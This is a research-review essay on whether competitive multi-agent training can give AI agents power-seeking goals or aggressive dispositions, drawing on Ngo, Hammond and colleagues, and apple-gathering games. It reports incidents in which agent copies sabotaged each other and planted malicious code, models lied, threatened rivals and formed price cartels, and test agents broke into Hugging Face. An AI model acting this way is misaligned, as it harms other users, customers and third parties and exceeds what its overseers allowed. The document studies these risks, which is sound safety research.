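In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, says that the participants in the 2019 exchange should instead have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy in a given environment, or that an agent will learn to seek it. Experiments in Gathering provide an answer for one small world, where attacking was advantageous under some combinations of apple supply and removal time but not others. They cannot show how common such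 conditions are elsewhere.

### How a small goal might grow

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, takes the possibility of ambitious AI more seriously than LeCun and Zador do. In *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), he distinguishes AIs that seek power as a means, AIs that want it for its own sake, and AIs that get it without trying, for example because people give it to them. He also separates what designers select an agent to do from what the agent wants. He suspects that AlphaStar was good at winning without understanding what winning was.

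In his account, an agent with goals of its own would have six abilities to some degree. It would understand that it is part of the world, consider long plans, judge them by their outcomes, care about large-scale and distant effects, pursue one plan coherently, and adapt as circumstances change. An agent in Gathering has hardly any of these, because it reacts to its current view and remembers nothing.

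Ngo thinks competition could contribute in two ways. First, it favours agents that consider more plans over a longer period, because they will tend to beat their rivals. Second, it could affect agents' goals. Agents that train against each other in a small setting might develop a goal of outcompeting each other and keep it when they operate on a much larger scale. Similarly, an agent that always got rewards for accumulating resources might come to want as many as possible.

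His evidence is that some people now hope to influence the whole world or the distant future, although evolution never selected humans for caring about events centuries away. If human ambition could grow like this, a small training environment could also produce large-scale goals.

Ngo calls predictions about how goals generalise speculative, and he gives reasons to doubt that goals will grow. One is that interaction between many agents also led humans to develop altruism. Replying to readers, he gives the example of a person who wants to put a cup on a table but would give up if this required solving world peace, because the goal came with an understood context. He says an AI's goals might have similar limits, but he is uncertain whether training would produce them by default.

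None of the experiments settles whether agents would keep pursuing a goal outside the setting where they learned it. To test this, researchers would have to place trained competitors in a much larger setting, without the old reward and with new ways to get ahead.

Even modest goals could have large effects. Ngo notes that humanity took over the world without a centuries-long plan, as many individuals each expanded their influence a little by making a slightly better tool or travelling slightly farther. He suggests that competition within a group of AIs could likewise teach its members to seek influence over the short term.

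### Contests that come from incentives and contests that come from character

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among parties with partly shared interests that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Overfishing therefore counts as conflict, even if no fisherman wishes the others ill. In one of their examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. Other diners lose out, although neither the assistant nor the user is trying to gain power over them.

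They also worry about dispositions, which are traits such as deceptiveness or vengefulness that an agent may show whatever its goal. Evolution plausibly selected for some of these traits in humans, and they think competitive training could do the same in AI. The risk is higher if developers judge agents by relative performance. Suppose two agents have five apples each, and one can destroy three of the other's apples by giving up one of its own. If its reward is the number of apples it has, doing this lowers its reward by 1. If its reward is its lead over the other agent, doing this raises its reward by 2, so it does better by being spiteful.

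One way to tell whether incentives or dispositions cause fighting is to change the rules and the agents separately. Incentives are responsible if the fighting stops when only the rules change, and dispositions are responsible if it stops when only the agents change. By this test, the apple supply in Gathering affects behavior through incentives, while the differences between the groups studied by Vallinder and Hughes come from the agents' dispositions.

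An experiment by Anthropic's researchers shows both causes. They told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about one another at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were blocking them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

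The instructions caused the contest, since only one language could win and identical agents fought over it. But how it ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, 98 percent of those with Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent, still trying to win under rules the others could accept, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. None of this was ambition, because locking out a colleague was only a way to finish the assigned rewrite.

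Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, provides evidence that training can create a ruthless disposition. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models in the test lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which the company trained without either. Nobody had hardwired dishonesty, which is a problem for LeCun's claim about how machines could acquire unwanted drives. But the behaviour appeared in a game about making money, and removing some of the training was enough to end it.

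Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such effect would persist in other tasks. In one of the few studies they found, Fu and colleagues (2023) reported that repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers.

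### Aggression under scarcity and the desire for power

People who see an early form of ambition in the apple-gatherers can point to human history, where rank began as a means to other things and became something people want for itself. During training, Ngo's resource-gathering agent might also come to want for itself something it first sought as a means. The private reward for tagging in Capture the Flag already shows one part of this process.

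But agents in Gathering shoot because attacking raises their expected reward, which requires no such desire. The evolutionary account does not predict ambition there either, because only the first of the six pressures is fully present in the game. Ambition would also be unlikely to originate in a human population that had contested food but no property, reputation or inheritance.

The lack of ambition in Gathering is therefore weak evidence that other training is safe. Adding the missing pressures one at a time would be more informative. Researchers could let agents keep what they gather, make past victories visible to others, and copy the winners' motives into the next generation. If agents then sought control in a new setting where control brought no reward, they would have something closer to a desire for power.

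### Peace among plentiful apples

Agents in Gathering fought less when apples were plentiful, which suggests that a society with enough for everyone would have little to fear from such agents. This is plausible, because competition caused by incentives should stop when the incentives go away. In many of Anthropic's runs, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in once they understood that their instructions conflicted.

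However, whether a resource is abundant depends on how much of it the agents can use. In the earlier arithmetic for Gathering, each agent could gather at most 0.25 apples per step, so a supply of 0.6 was more than enough for two, and an attacker lost 2 apples. Suppose better agents can gather 0.5 each. The same supply now gives them only 0.3 each, and an attacker loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 apples. But while the rival is gone, the attacker gathers 0.5 per step instead of 0.3, which brings 25 × 0.2 = 5 extra apples. The attacker now has a net gain of 2.6 apples, although neither the orchard nor the agents' reward has changed. Something similar happened in the commons game when the agents' own skill made the apples scarce.

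Some things are always scarce. Only one player can win a match, and the program in Anthropic's experiment could be rewritten in only one language. Conflict can also start without a shortage. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options.

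Agents at peace with one another may also harm everyone else. Anthropic's researchers had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same cost, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. These agents would score well on the peace and equality measures usually used in the orchard games, but their customers would pay more.

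### From small agents to capable ones

The agents in Gathering had networks at least tens of thousands of times smaller than a modern language model, so it is unclear how much they can show about more capable systems. But whether an attack increases an agent's reward does not depend on the size of its network. A more capable agent can carry out plans that a weaker one cannot, such as walling in its opponents, and if Ngo is right, competition will reward agents that plan further ahead. On this view, small agents show which behavior the incentives favor, and larger ones would pursue it more effectively.

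The observed effects of capability are less consistent. Larger networks fought more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. GPT-5 was a worse king than GPT-4o, while Mythos 5 usually made peace where older models kept fighting. A capable agent can recognise that a contest is pointless, which the agents in Gathering cannot. Language models also have habits from their training text and from developers' efforts to make them behave well, so how they act depends on much more than the game's rewards.

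Anthropic's researchers conclude that capability and willingness to cooperate can vary independently. Their most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, and could use force more quickly. A truce can undo most of the damage in a shared codebase, but an early attack might be harder to reverse elsewhere.

Anderson argues that capability could make groups of agents more ambitious even if no single agent changes. An agent with a large goal is more likely to get stuck and recruit others, so the groups that form would tend to have large goals. Ambitious goals might also spread more readily within a group, and attempts to shut groups down would leave the most persistent ones. Anderson calls the evidence mixed. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found one another mainly after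 getting stuck, which fits his argument, but they kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, cited in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), argue that AI capable of evolving might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. If they are right, a system's ability to copy itself, vary and compete matters as much as its intelligence. The orchard agents with evolved motives could do all three to a limited extent, with networks far simpler than a language model's.

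Future environments may contain more of the missing pressures, because some researchers want to add them. Anthropic's researchers note that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. They call for environments with the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on humans, hoping that agents will learn to coordinate. Lasting reputations would discourage cheating, but they would also give agents a visible rank that brings rewards. Whether agents learned to be trustworthy or to seek status would depend on which behavior improved their reputations.
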